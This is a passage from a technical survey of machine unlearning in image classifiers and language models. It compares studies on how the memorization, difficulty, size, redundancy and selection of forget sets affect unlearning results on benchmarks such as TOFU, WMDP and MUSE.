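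To see whether this holds outside a controlled setting, Krishnan and colleagues tested OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. They collected facts about capital cities, book authors and various Wikipedia subjects, and counted how often the two names in each fact occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the training data. They then unlearned 100 facts from either the most frequent or the least frequent third, and used the middle third as retain data. For the same loss of utility, scores on reworded questions fell less for the frequent facts. Even when the model stopped giving the answer to a frequent fact, its score on a true-or-false version of the question stayed at 99% or above.

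The OLMo result alone could be due to fame, because a capital that is mentioned often also has many other facts attached to it, and those might help the model recover the name. The invented people have no such connections, so the controlled experiment makes frequency itself a more likely cause, although the biographies that appeared more often also appeared in more wordings. TOFU cannot reveal this effect because the model is trained on every question-answer pair the same number of times.

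### Examples the model would get right anyway

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, approached the same problem with image classifiers. They used an existing measure of how much a model depends on a single training example. For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ in a dataset $D$, the memorization score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

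where $A(D)$ stands for the models that training on $D$ can produce. The first term is the chance that a model trained on the image classifies it correctly, and the second is the chance for a model that never saw it.

Suppose a model has a 100% chance of labelling an ordinary photograph of a horse correctly if it trained on the photograph, and a 99% chance if it didn't. The photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.01. If the photograph were mislabelled "ship", a model would have to memorise that label to give it reliably. The two chances might then be 100% and 2%, for a score of 0.98. Most high-scoring images are mislabelled or atypical.

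Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets of 3,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. One held the images with the lowest scores, one those closest to 0.5, and one those with the highest. They judged each unlearning method by how closely it matched the retrained reference:

$$\mathrm{ToW}=(1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}}),$$

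where each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the reference on that set of images. ToW is short for "tug of war", and a perfect match scores 1.

Most methods did best on the forget set with the lowest memorization scores and worst on the set with the highest. The original model, before any unlearning, also did well on the lowest-scoring set and very badly on the highest-scoring one. Its good result follows from the definition of memorization: a model retrained without barely memorized images still classifies them correctly, so unlearning has almost nothing to change.

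Random labelling and SalUn showed the opposite pattern. Random labelling trains the model to give forget images wrong labels, and SalUn does the same but updates only the weights that matter most for those images. Both sharply lower accuracy on the forget set. This is appropriate for highly memorised images, which the retrained reference model also gets wrong, but not for ordinary ones.

Most images in datasets like CIFAR-10 are barely memorised, so a random forget set consists mainly of images that need no unlearning. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier without a random tenth of its images, and it still classified about 95% of the omitted images correctly. A model that had unlearned nothing would classify nearly all of them correctly, only about five points more than the retrained model. A small minority of images accounts for almost all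 of that gap, so average accuracy on the forget set changes little whether or not a method unlearns them.

The same item can be trivial to unlearn in a test of record deletion and very hard in a test of knowledge removal, because the two tests define success differently. If a request covers one copy of a widely repeated fact, a model retrained without that copy still knows the fact, so doing nothing is nearly correct. If the aim is to remove the fact itself, every copy makes the task harder. This difference explains why the typical images, which resemble many others, were the easiest to unlearn, while the biographies that appeared ten times as often were harder.

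### Splitting the forget set by difficulty

Because different methods did best on different sets, Zhao and colleagues proposed dividing a forget set before unlearning it. Their procedure, RUM (Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm), groups items that the model has memorized to a similar degree. It then unlearns one group at a time and can use a different method for each. While it works on one group, the groups it has not yet unlearned stay in the retain set.

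The test of RUM used a forget set of 3,000 images, 1,000 from each level of memorization. The control split the same set into random thirds. The table gives ToW for four methods. Fine-tuning means further training on the retain set alone, L1-sparse adds a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and NegGrad+ is the classifier version of GradDiff.

| Dataset and order of removal | Fine-tuning | L1-sparse | NegGrad+ | SalUn |
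|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all at once | 0.849 | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.731 |
| CIFAR-10, random thirds | 0.712 | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.727 |
| CIFAR-10, thirds by memorization | 0.937 | 0.900 | 0.879 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100, all at once | 0.734 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-100, random thirds | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.538 |
| CIFAR-100, thirds by memorization | 0.784 | 0.883 | 0.921 | 0.614 |

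Sorting by memorization improved every method, while random splitting made every method worse, so the gain does not come from working in smaller batches. SalUn improved partly because later steps repaired the damage its first step had done to ordinary images. The best result on CIFAR-10, 0.965, came from leaving the barely memorized images alone, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorized group.

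The results probably overstate somewhat how well that combination works. Zhao and colleagues chose the method for each group from their earlier experiments on the same dataset, and the larger sets in those experiments included the same images. The combination's margin over fine-tuning alone in sorted thirds is also within the error bars. A random forget set would contain fewer hard images than one with equal thirds, so treating them separately would help less.

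Computing the memorization scores means training many models with and without each example, which could take more compute than the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Zhao and colleagues found that a substitute based on the model's confidence took less compute and gave similar improvements. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) has since used the original scores to build forget sets of graded difficulty.

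The score suits image classifiers because each image has one right label. For language models, researchers more often treat a passage as memorised when the model can reproduce it word for word. Krishnan and colleagues cite Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), who unlearned memorised passages from GPT-Neo and found that verbatim memorisation made unlearning harder there too.

In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), larger language models had memorised more of the target before unlearning, especially in its original wording. After unlearning with SimNPO or the paper's own method, MASC, models of all sizes had similar forget scores, and the larger ones kept more utility. In the biography experiment, however, larger models retained more of what they were meant to forget. This difference appeared in biography completion, a format absent from the unlearning data, so forget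 tests closer to the training format could easily fail to detect it.

### Searching for the hardest forget set

Instead of sorting examples by a known property, Fan and colleagues searched directly for the forget set on which unlearning fails most completely. They gave each training example $z_i$ a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 if it belongs to the forget set and 0 if not, and fixed the size of the set at $m$. The search is a bi-level problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another:

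$$\min_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w);z_i)+\gamma\lVert w\rVert_2^2
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\theta_u(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i (1-2w_i)\,\ell(\theta;z_i).$$

The inner problem, on the right, performs the unlearning by lowering the loss $\ell$ on retained examples, where $1-2w_i=1$, and raising it on forget examples, where $1-2w_i=-1$. The outer problem is to find the forget set on which the unlearned model $\theta_u(w)$ still has the lowest loss. The $\gamma$ term stabilizes this search.

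Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation, because every change to the forget set changes the unlearned model. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using only the sign of each gradient in the inner training. A tiny change in the example weights $w$ almost never flips a sign, so they can treat the unlearned model as fixed while they adjust $w$. The slope of the outer objective with respect to each example's weight is then $\ell(\theta_u;z_i)+2\gamma w_i$. The search unlearns the current selection, shifts weight towards the examples the unlearned model still predicts best, and repeats this about twenty times.

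The table compares random and hardest forget sets, each a tenth of CIFAR-10. "Error" is the percentage of forget images the model gets wrong. "Gap" is the distance from the retrained reference, in percentage points, averaged over four measures: that error, a test of whether the forget images look like training data, accuracy on the retain set, and accuracy on the test set. CF-k continues training on the retain data but updates only the last layer. Boundary shrinking is another method that assigns wrong labels.

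| Method | Random: error | Random: gap | Hardest: error | Hardest: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 5.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.08 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| CF-k | 0.02 | 4.36 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 12.42 | 9.91 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| SalUn | 1.48 | 1.89 | 0.96 | 24.51 |
| Random labelling | 3.59 | 4.38 | 1.93 | 24.88 |
| Boundary shrinking | 5.72 | 6.84 | 29.75 | 37.22 |

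The best method changes from SalUn on random sets to CF-k on the hardest ones. However, the reference row shows that a model retrained without these hardest images still classifies every one of them correctly, so their memorization scores must be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of image easiest, and in both studies the methods that assign wrong labels do badly on them. The two papers differ only in how they define difficulty. Zhao and colleagues consider a set hard if the model needs large changes to match the reference, while the search selects images that the model can still predict after unlearning.

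CF-k's success on the hardest sets is therefore weak evidence of good unlearning, because there is almost nothing to remove. On random sets, it got only 0.02% of the forget images wrong, against 5.28% for the retrained model, so it had removed almost nothing. The hardest sets are useful for exposing methods that remove too much. After SalUn, the membership test classed 96% of the images as never having been in the training data, compared with none for the retrained model.

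In a set of celebrity photographs used to predict hair colour, many of the images that Fan and colleagues' search selected showed blonde women, a common combination that the model learns easily. They also tested an image generator with prompts that combined ten objects with ten painting styles, and tried to remove ten of the hundred combinations. The generator stopped producing accurate pictures for a random ten but still produced them for the ten hardest to remove. It could probably reassemble the removed combinations from other prompts that cover the same objects and styles.

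How representative such sets are depends on who makes the requests. The people who ask a company to delete their data are unlikely to be exactly those whose data the model needs least. Real requests will more likely mix common and unusual records, as Zhao and colleagues expect. The hardest sets give steadier results. The standard deviation of SCRUB's error was about 20 points across ten random sets and 0.01 across the hardest ones. But any narrow selection of similar images would reduce the variation, so steadier results don't show that a set is typical.

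Which forget set is the worst case also depends on how failure is defined. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) notes that difficulty depends on both the data to be deleted and the criterion for forgetting. Fan and colleagues themselves ask whether retraining can define exact unlearning when it leaves the model's answers on these images unchanged. Retraining can define it when the request is to delete records, but not when the request is to remove knowledge.

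### Averages that hide exposed individuals

Accuracy is a crude measure of privacy, because a model can classify an image correctly both before and after unlearning, and an attacker may still be able to tell from its confidence that the image was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, studied attacks designed to distinguish examples a model has unlearned from examples it never saw. If unlearning works perfectly, the attacker can only guess and will be right half the time.

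Most evaluations use a population attack, which applies one rule, such as a single confidence threshold, to every example. This works poorly because examples differ too much. A model may be 99% confident about a typical photograph whether or not it was trained on it. Its confidence about an unusual photograph might be 30% if it was never trained on it and 60% after unlearning. That difference shows that the unusual photograph was in the training data, but a threshold low enough to detect it would also flag many typical photographs that were not.

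Hayes and colleagues therefore built a separate attacker for each image. They trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method 40 times on every classifier, each time with a different forget set of 200 images from one class. For every image in that class, this gave them 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it. They converted each model's probability $q$ for the correct label into a score $s=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and fitted a normal distribution to each group. For a new model, the estimated probability that it once trained on the image is

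$$p=\frac{\mathcal N(s;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal N(s;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal N(s;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)},$$

where $u$ marks the models that unlearned the image and $n$ those that never saw it.

Before unlearning, the population attack and the individual attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, SCRUB and L1-sparse, the population attack was right less than 55% of the time, which looks like near-complete protection. The individual attack was generally right more often, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the usual tests substantially overstate privacy. They saw a similar difference between the attacks with PaLM 2, a language model.

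Even a correct average of 55% can describe very different situations. The attacker might have a 55% chance of being right about each of 100 people, or might identify ten of them with certainty and guess about the other 90, since $(10\times100\%+90\times50\%)/100=55\%$. Hayes and colleagues found large differences of this kind. Several methods protected some images in the forget set and left others more exposed than before. SCRUB and L1-sparse also made over half of the training images outside the forget set easier to identify.

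One cause is that examples unlearn at different speeds, so any single stopping point is too early for some and too late for others. A simple attempt to choose a stopping point for each example did not help. The attack assumes an opponent who knows the training procedure and can train hundreds of models, which few outsiders could do. It is more realistic for a developer who wants to know how bad the exposure could be, though training so many models takes a lot of compute. The attack also casts some doubt on RUM's advice to leave barely memorised items alone. Zhao and colleagues chose that step based on accuracy and left the privacy effects of removing groups in sequence to later work.

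### Requests that do not match what the model knows

A person who asks a company to erase their personal details cannot see which details the model has learned, so the request may omit facts the model knows and include facts it never saw. *Confess What You Know* tested both errors on TOFU. The experimenters divided 15 question-answer pairs about each of 20 invented authors into three groups of five: known and requested, known but not requested, and requested but never learned. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the two known groups and all the pairs about the other 180 authors, then applied gradient ascent.

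A short calculation predicts what one update does to other data. Write $\mathcal L_F$ for the average loss on the forget set $F$ and $g_F=\nabla\mathcal L_F(\theta)$ for its gradient. Gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta+\eta g_F$. For any other dataset $D$ with gradient $g_D$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal L_D(\theta')=\mathcal L_D(\theta)+\langle g_D,\theta'-\theta\rangle+O(\eta^2),
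\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\Delta\mathcal L_D\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,g_D\rangle.$$

The damage to $D$ depends on how far the two gradients point the same way. If they are at right angles, the update leaves $D$ almost unchanged. If $F$ contains equal numbers of known facts ($K$) and never-learned facts ($N$), its gradient is the average of theirs, and the damage to the retain set $R$ is

$$\Delta\mathcal L_R\approx\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_K,g_R\rangle+\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_N,g_R\rangle.$$

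The first term is the ordinary side effect of removing something the model knows. The second is the damage from trying to remove something it doesn't know, which has no benefit. When the experimenters recomputed both terms at each step, the second was much larger, probably in part because of the size of the gradient. The loss is nearly flat around an answer the model is almost certain of, so known facts produce only small gradients at first, while answers the model finds unlikely produce large ones even though there is no stored fact to remove. Because the formula describes a single small step, it can predict which data the model will get worse on most, but not the final scores.

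The table gives the measured probability of the correct answers before unlearning and after 60 steps.

| Facts | Before | Request covers known facts only | Request adds never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retained authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the second column of results, the facts missing from the request fell only about as far as facts about different authors (0.624 against 0.658). Forgetting five facts about a person had almost no specific effect on the other five, and their loss came from general damage. This is a failure if the person wants the model to forget them, but correct if the request was only to delete particular records. Facts about real people are more interconnected than TOFU's, so forgetting might spread further among them.

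Adding the never-learned facts to the forget set cut the probability of correct answers about retained authors from 0.658 to 0.412. The requested facts ended up at almost the same level in both runs, so more thorough forgetting does not fully explain the extra damage. The damage looks smaller in the text the model writes, where word overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.640 to 0.609. The experiment used only plain gradient ascent, without retain data.

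The same mistake can occur in a benchmark if the training meant to teach the model the facts fails. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) examines such failures in benchmarks for models that handle images and text.

### Building the forget set from the model's own answers

To avoid both errors, *Confess What You Know* proposes asking the model what it knows and using the answers as the forget set. The method, CONFS, needs no access to the training data. It starts from a person's name and asks the model five times to recall everything about them. GPT-4o then breaks the answers into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as an author, "birth city" and "Taipei". If the object has details of its own, CONFS asks a follow-up question, such as when a book came out.

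CONFS turns each fact into a question and asks the model five more times. A second model checks whether the new answers contradict the original, and CONFS drops the fact if they do so too often. The whole process takes about four minutes per person.

On TOFU, the experimenters could compare the result with the 400 pairs the model had trained on. They scored the match with F1, which combines recall (the share of true facts recovered) and precision (the share of listed facts that match true ones).

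| Forget set | Pairs | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall of question-answer pairs | 392 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 0.123 |
| RWKU's procedure | 4,000 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.195 |
| CONFS without the consistency check | 757 | 0.375 | 0.227 | 0.283 |
| CONFS | 300 | 0.378 | 0.430 | 0.402 |

The consistency check removed more than half of the pairs and nearly doubled precision without lowering recall. The F1 of 0.402 is still low, but it understates the overlap because many TOFU answers contain several facts in one sentence, and the judge gave no credit when CONFS covered them in separate questions. In more than half of the missed pairs, at least one of the facts was in the CONFS set.

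Better-matched sets also did less damage. By the experimenters' count, 54% of the facts in the CONFS set were outside the true set, compared with 68% for RWKU's procedure and 91% for free recall. The loss on retained authors, 0.45 before unlearning, rose by 0.11 with the CONFS set, 0.31 with RWKU's procedure and 3.53 with free recall. This is suggestive at most, because there are only three forget sets and they also differ in length and style. A perfect match did not guarantee a good result. Under gradient ascent, the true forget set reduced the retained authors' probability to 0.331, while the CONFS set left it at 0.621 and removed slightly less of the target (0.372 against 0.303).

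On ten real people from RWKU, CONFS made little difference with gradient ascent or NPO. It lowered the score on forget questions from 0.065 to 0.060 with gradient ascent and left it at 0.080 with NPO. It helped more when the model learned to refuse, lowering the score from 0.525 to 0.368, but the score on neighbouring facts also fell, from 0.529 to 0.488.

The method handles facts about people and other named things, and would need changes for long narratives or practical skills. It cannot identify the source of what the model learned, and a false claim that the model consistently repeats stays in the forget set. Including such a claim is reasonable when someone wants the model to stop making claims about them, but less so when they want records deleted. Sending a person's details to GPT-4o is also awkward when handling a privacy request, although two open-weight models did the same job almost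 as well, with F1 scores of 0.382 and 0.373.

The larger problem is that CONFS can miss facts the model knows, because it lists only what the model outputs in reply to a name and a few follow-up questions. A fact that the model gives only in reply to more specific questions never enters the forget set, and the experiment with omitted facts suggests that unlearning the rest will not remove it.

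## Size, redundancy and coverage of the forget set

A forget set built by questioning the model will miss some facts, and so will most sets that a company assembles from its own files. These gaps matter less the further unlearning spreads beyond the examples it trains on. On WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, it spreads so far that training on thirty documents can be as effective as training on six hundred. It spreads much less for facts about a single author.

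### Thirty documents in place of six hundred

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, looked for coresets, which are small parts of a forget set that give nearly the same measured result as the whole. WMDP comes with about 25,000 articles, but the standard RMU run uses only the first 600, which the researchers treated as the full set. They applied RMU and NPO to Zephyr-7B using random subsets of 10%, 5% and 1% (60, 30 and 6 documents). They measured forgetting by "unlearning effectiveness", which is 100 minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions, so random guessing scores 75. The table gives effectiveness followed by MMLU accuracy, and the random-subset results are averages over five draws.

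| Method and field | Before unlearning | All 600 documents | Random 10% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 35.35 / 58.48 | 69.46 / 57.48 | 72.43 / 56.66 | 72.03 / 56.69 |
| NPO, biology | 35.35 / 58.48 | 74.11 / 52.20 | 74.50 / 50.69 | 72.47 / 54.12 |
| RMU, cyber | 55.51 / 58.48 | 73.57 / 57.85 | 73.96 / 57.95 | 73.32 / 57.89 |
| NPO, cyber | 55.51 / 58.48 | 68.19 / 56.79 | 68.21 / 56.88 | 67.19 / 57.23 |

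Using RMU to unlearn a random 5% of the biology documents lowered the model's score on the hazardous questions slightly more than unlearning the full forget set did, and lowered its MMLU score by 0.8 points more. RMU reached similar results with 1% of the documents, while NPO needed about 5%.

Pal and colleagues also tried three rules for picking the subset. GraNd picks the documents that produce the largest gradients during unlearning. Moderate groups documents by the model's internal representations and picks those at a typical distance from the centre of their group. Min-K% Prob picks the documents the model seems to have memorised best, judging by the probabilities it assigns to the least likely words in each. Most differences from random selection were no larger than the variation between random draws. The clearest exception was NPO on biology, where 5% chosen by GraNd scored 75.19 on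 effectiveness and 56.55 on MMLU, against 72.47 and 54.12 for a random 5%.

The results on MUSE, the benchmark of copyrighted text, were less consistent. On its Harry Potter half, RMU with a random 5% of the forget set left about as much knowledge of the forgotten text as RMU with the full set (19.4 against 18.7) and preserved more of the retained knowledge (54.6 against 40.3). On news articles, NPO with the full set cut verbatim recall from 58.3 to zero, while NPO with a random 10% cut it only to 20.5. The 10% result is arguably better, because the retrained reference model scores 20.8. But MUSE's privacy score, which should be near zero, was −98.7 before unlearning and −99.6 after unlearning on the 10% subset, so by that measure the forgotten articles were still as recognisable as before. With RMU on news, the score for forgotten knowledge had a standard deviation of 22 points across random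 10% subsets, so the result depended heavily on which subset was drawn.

### Distinct examples and updates

The small subsets needed many more passes. RMU normally makes one pass over the 600 WMDP documents, and the coreset effect appeared only when Pal and colleagues trained for longer than that. The 1% subset needed more than 70 passes to catch up. Multiplying documents by passes for the settings they used gives

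$$600\times 1 \;=\; 60\times 10 \;=\; 30\times 20 \;=\; 6\times 100 \;=\; 600.$$

Every run therefore used 600 documents, counting repeats, and made the same number of weight updates because the batch size was fixed. The NPO runs on WMDP likewise each used 560 documents.

For a fixed number of updates, replacing 600 different documents with 30 documents shown twenty times each barely changes the score. This does not mean that 30 documents need only a twentieth of the updates. A researcher who fixed the number of passes instead could have concluded that small forget sets fail, when the 30-document run had only made a twentieth as many updates.

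The NPO runs on MUSE differ in how much data they process. On news, five passes over the 10% subset equal half a pass over the full set, while twelve passes over the 5% subset equal 0.6 of a pass. This may help explain why verbatim recall fell further with the 5% subset (to 7.4) than with the 10% subset (to 20.5).

The same ambiguity affects evidence that seems to contradict the coreset effect. In *RapidUn* (2025), every method removed behaviour tied to a planted trigger more fully as the forget set grew from 10 to 80 examples, with all other training settings unchanged. If those settings included the number of passes over the data, the larger sets also led to more updates.

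Variety did affect how long the forgetting lasted. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO models on unrelated maths problems or news, some of the forgotten knowledge returned, in some cases faster and more completely in models that had unlearned from a small subset. The numbers of updates were equal, so this probably reflects the smaller number of distinct examples. Pal and colleagues suggest that later training on more data than the subset contained can overpower unlearning. A developer who expects others to fine-tune the model therefore has a reason to use the full set, and the standard scores would not show it. By contrast, adversarial prompts lowered effectiveness by similar amounts for the 5% subset (20.7 points) and the full set (21.8 points).

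### Why so few examples are enough

Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to keywords. They used OpenAI's o1 to pick out the words connected with chemistry, biology or disease in each subset, then ran RMU on those words alone, in their original order. After 300 passes, this produced most of the effect of using the complete passages. When given the start of a forget document, models unlearned on the full set, on a 5% subset and on keywords all continued with nonsense. The keyword model repeated "were" and "and" for several lines. Random subsets also contained more than their share of the keywords, with about 14% of the full set's keywords appearing in a random 5% of the documents.

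The experiment shows that a subject's vocabulary is enough to cause most of the measured forgetting. It does not show that hazardous terms are responsible, because o1 was told to pick any word related to biology, and one of the sample passages is about the bacteria that cause ordinary urinary infections. A run on the words o1 did not pick would be a useful control, since enough passes over almost any part of these documents might have a similar effect.

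One explanation for the coreset effect is that the forget data are redundant. Papers on the same few topics repeat terms and facts, so a small sample represents the rest. Pal and colleagues suspect such correlation and expect the effect to shrink if the examples were independent. Individual documents also seem to contain redundant text. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025), hiding up to about 30% of the tokens in each forget example hardly affected unlearning. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), by contrast, the share of facts that survived unlearning rose from 0.4% to 6.7% as the number of unconnected facts to forget grew from 50 to 1,000. All of those facts were in the forget set, so this does not test a coreset, but it suggests that unlearning one fact did little to help with the others.

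Redundancy cannot be the whole explanation on WMDP, though. RMU made the model fail the benchmark's 1,273 biology questions about as thoroughly with six papers as with 600, yet six papers cannot contain the answers to most of those questions. RMU must therefore be suppressing the subject as a whole. This fits both its damage to introductory virology and the keyword experiment, in which ordinary biological vocabulary was enough for unlearning.

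The test is also undemanding when it consists only of WMDP accuracy and an overall MMLU score, because such suppression then looks like success. On a test that measured precision, a forget set of 600 documents might well do better than one of 30, because more varied documents could define the boundary of the subject better. Pal and colleagues' utility scores do not test this. Comparing questions whose source papers were in the subset with those whose source papers were not would help separate redundancy from suppression.

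### Choosing the forget data deliberately

If a subset of the forget set can replace the whole, choosing it carefully might reduce the damage to other knowledge. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) found that unlearning did more damage when the forget examples were widely scattered in the model's internal representation. Their method, UPCORE, therefore removes outliers. It repeatedly splits the examples at random, based on the model's activations at the last token of each question, and drops the 10% of examples that become isolated after the fewest splits.

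The UPCORE paper tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with six topics from Counterfact, a set of short factual prompts such as "The capital of France is". The controls were the complete forget set and a random subset the same size as UPCORE's. The table gives word overlap with the correct answers after ten passes of gradient ascent, along with TOFU's combined model utility.

| Forget training data | Forget set | Neighbouring facts | Model utility |
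|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| Complete set | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE's 90% | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

UPCORE preserved much more utility than a random subset while forgetting almost as much. Because any single stopping point can favour one data set over another, Patil and colleagues also plotted forgetting against retention throughout training and measured the area under the curve. On Counterfact they report gains of three to seven points on a 100-point scale. On longer trivia questions, the gain over random choice was at most about 1.4 points.

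The model also lost the facts that UPCORE pruned from the forget set. Under gradient ascent, overlap on them fell from 1.00 to 0.053, and overlap on facts pruned at random fell to 0.022. Patil and colleagues call this positive transfer and count it as a benefit. But in the same runs, neighbouring facts that the model was supposed to keep lost more than three quarters of their score. Both effects probably occur because the method removes most of the knowledge close to its examples. A more precise method would do less damage but leave more of the pruned facts in place, so UPCORE's pruning is safest with less precise methods. Pruning also suits removing a subject better than deleting records on request, since each pruned record belongs to somebody who asked for its deletion.

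UPCORE starts from a complete forget set. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, start from an unwanted output $y$ and a large training corpus, and have to find both the forget and the retain data. Their method, RASLIK, scores each training example $x$ by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as that of the output:

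$$\rho(y,x)=\frac{\langle\nabla\ell(y;\theta),\nabla\ell(x;\theta)\rangle}{\lVert\nabla\ell(y;\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x;\theta)\rVert}.$$

The highest-scoring examples become the forget set and the lowest-scoring ones the retain set. To save computation, RASLIK compares short random projections of the gradients instead of the full gradients. The projections add some noise to the choice of borderline examples. Liu and colleagues consider this noise an advantage.

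The gradient calculation used earlier for TOFU explains why this works. Raising the loss on examples with a high $\rho$ also raises the loss on $y$, as does lowering the loss on examples with a negative $\rho$, so RASLIK's retain data help with the forgetting.

Liu and colleagues trained a model to answer any prompt beginning "Howdy!" with science fiction by mixing 5,000 such examples into 52,000 ordinary instructions. They then used GradDiff to unlearn this behaviour. On OLMo-2-7B, forget and retain data selected by RASLIK raised the average probability that a response was not science fiction to 0.911. The figure was 0.040 with data drawn at random from the whole corpus, and 0.874 with an "oracle" that drew its forget set from the labelled target examples. Keeping RASLIK's forget set but choosing the retain data at random lowered the figure to 0.466, so much of the benefit came from the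 choice of retain data.

Random selection is a much weaker baseline here than in Pal and Patil's work, because they sampled from known targets, whereas fewer than one in ten examples in this mixed corpus were targets. On the other dataset, about a virtual world, random selection did about as well as RASLIK on OLMo-2 with GradDiff.

Liu and colleagues also diluted the oracle's forget set with unrelated examples. On Pythia-2.8B, a set with only 25% real targets suppressed the science fiction almost as well as a pure one (0.988 against 0.995). They take results like this as evidence that some randomness helps, but redundancy is a simpler explanation, because a quarter of the targets may be all the method needs. The comparison is also between two badly damaged models, which scored only 0.133 and 0.147 on ordinary prompts.

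Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, point out that the top-scoring examples may be near copies of each other. Their method starts with 10 or 20 known examples of the unwanted material and averages their gradients to get a forget direction $g_f$. It then builds a small forget set whose gradients, added together with non-negative weights, come as close as possible to $g_f$. For the retain set, it first removes the part of each remaining gradient that lies along the forget direction,

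$$g_x^{\perp}=g_x-\frac{\langle g_x,g_f\rangle}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f,$$

and then picks representative examples from clusters of what is left. The projection affects only the selection, since training still uses each example's full gradient.

In a test of GRACE, 200 biology items from WMDP were hidden among 20,000 medical instructions, and 100 Harry Potter items from MUSE among 15,000 general ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE found 82% of the hidden biology items, compared with 62% for RASLIK and 56% for a search by text similarity. On Harry Potter, text similarity found 48%, GRACE 47% and RASLIK 29%. GRACE was not compared with random selection.

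Finding more of the right data hardly changed the forgetting score. With Qwen-2.5-3B, RASLIK found only 14 of the 90 target Harry Potter items, for a total of 24 out of 100 including the 10 it was given. For any one unlearning method, average forget quality differed by at most 0.012 between the three selection rules. However, a language model acting as judge ranked GRACE's models worst for leaking forgotten answers. Bushipaka and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GRACE improves utility without sacrificing forgetting.

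The selection rule had a much larger effect on utility, and the effect varied by method. The table gives model utility for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the two datasets.

| Method | Text similarity | RASLIK | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.210 | 0.300 | 0.460 |
| SimNPO | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.525 |
| NPO | 0.490 | 0.365 | 0.460 |
| RMU | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.265 |

GradDiff ranks last when the data is chosen by text similarity, but is level with NPO when the data is chosen by GRACE. Testing GradDiff on GRACE's data and NPO on RASLIK's would therefore show GradDiff ahead because of the data, not the method. Comparisons of unlearning methods need to use the same selection rule for every method, and should preferably be repeated with another rule. The standard deviations reach 0.14, so the smaller differences may be noise.

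To see whether the forget set or the retain set mattered, Bushipaka and colleagues replaced GRACE's forget set with RASLIK's and kept GRACE's retain set. Under SimNPO, utility fell from 0.57 to 0.55 on biology and from 0.48 to 0.45 on Harry Potter. The forget set may contribute a little, but differences this small are weak evidence of that.

### How much of an entity the set covers

The coreset results concern subjects that a method can suppress as a whole. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether an incomplete set is also enough to remove a person. They used TOFU's fictional authors and treated an author's 20 question-answer training pairs as the complete target set. They built a second forget set of 20 pairs from the author's name alone. The model wrote questions about the author, answered them and checked its answers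 several times, and the researchers kept the pairs it consistently accepted.

They unlearned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each set and tested it on the target set. In the table, preference optimization means training the model to refuse. Forget quality is TOFU's p-value, where higher is better.

| Method | Forget quality, target set | Forget quality, constructed set | Probability of true answer, target set | Probability of true answer, constructed set |
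|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.174 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| GradDiff | 0.360 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.114 |
| KL minimisation | 0.243 | 0.101 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Preference optimization | 0.298 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.376 |
| NPO | 0.525 | 0.088 | 0.034 | 0.508 |

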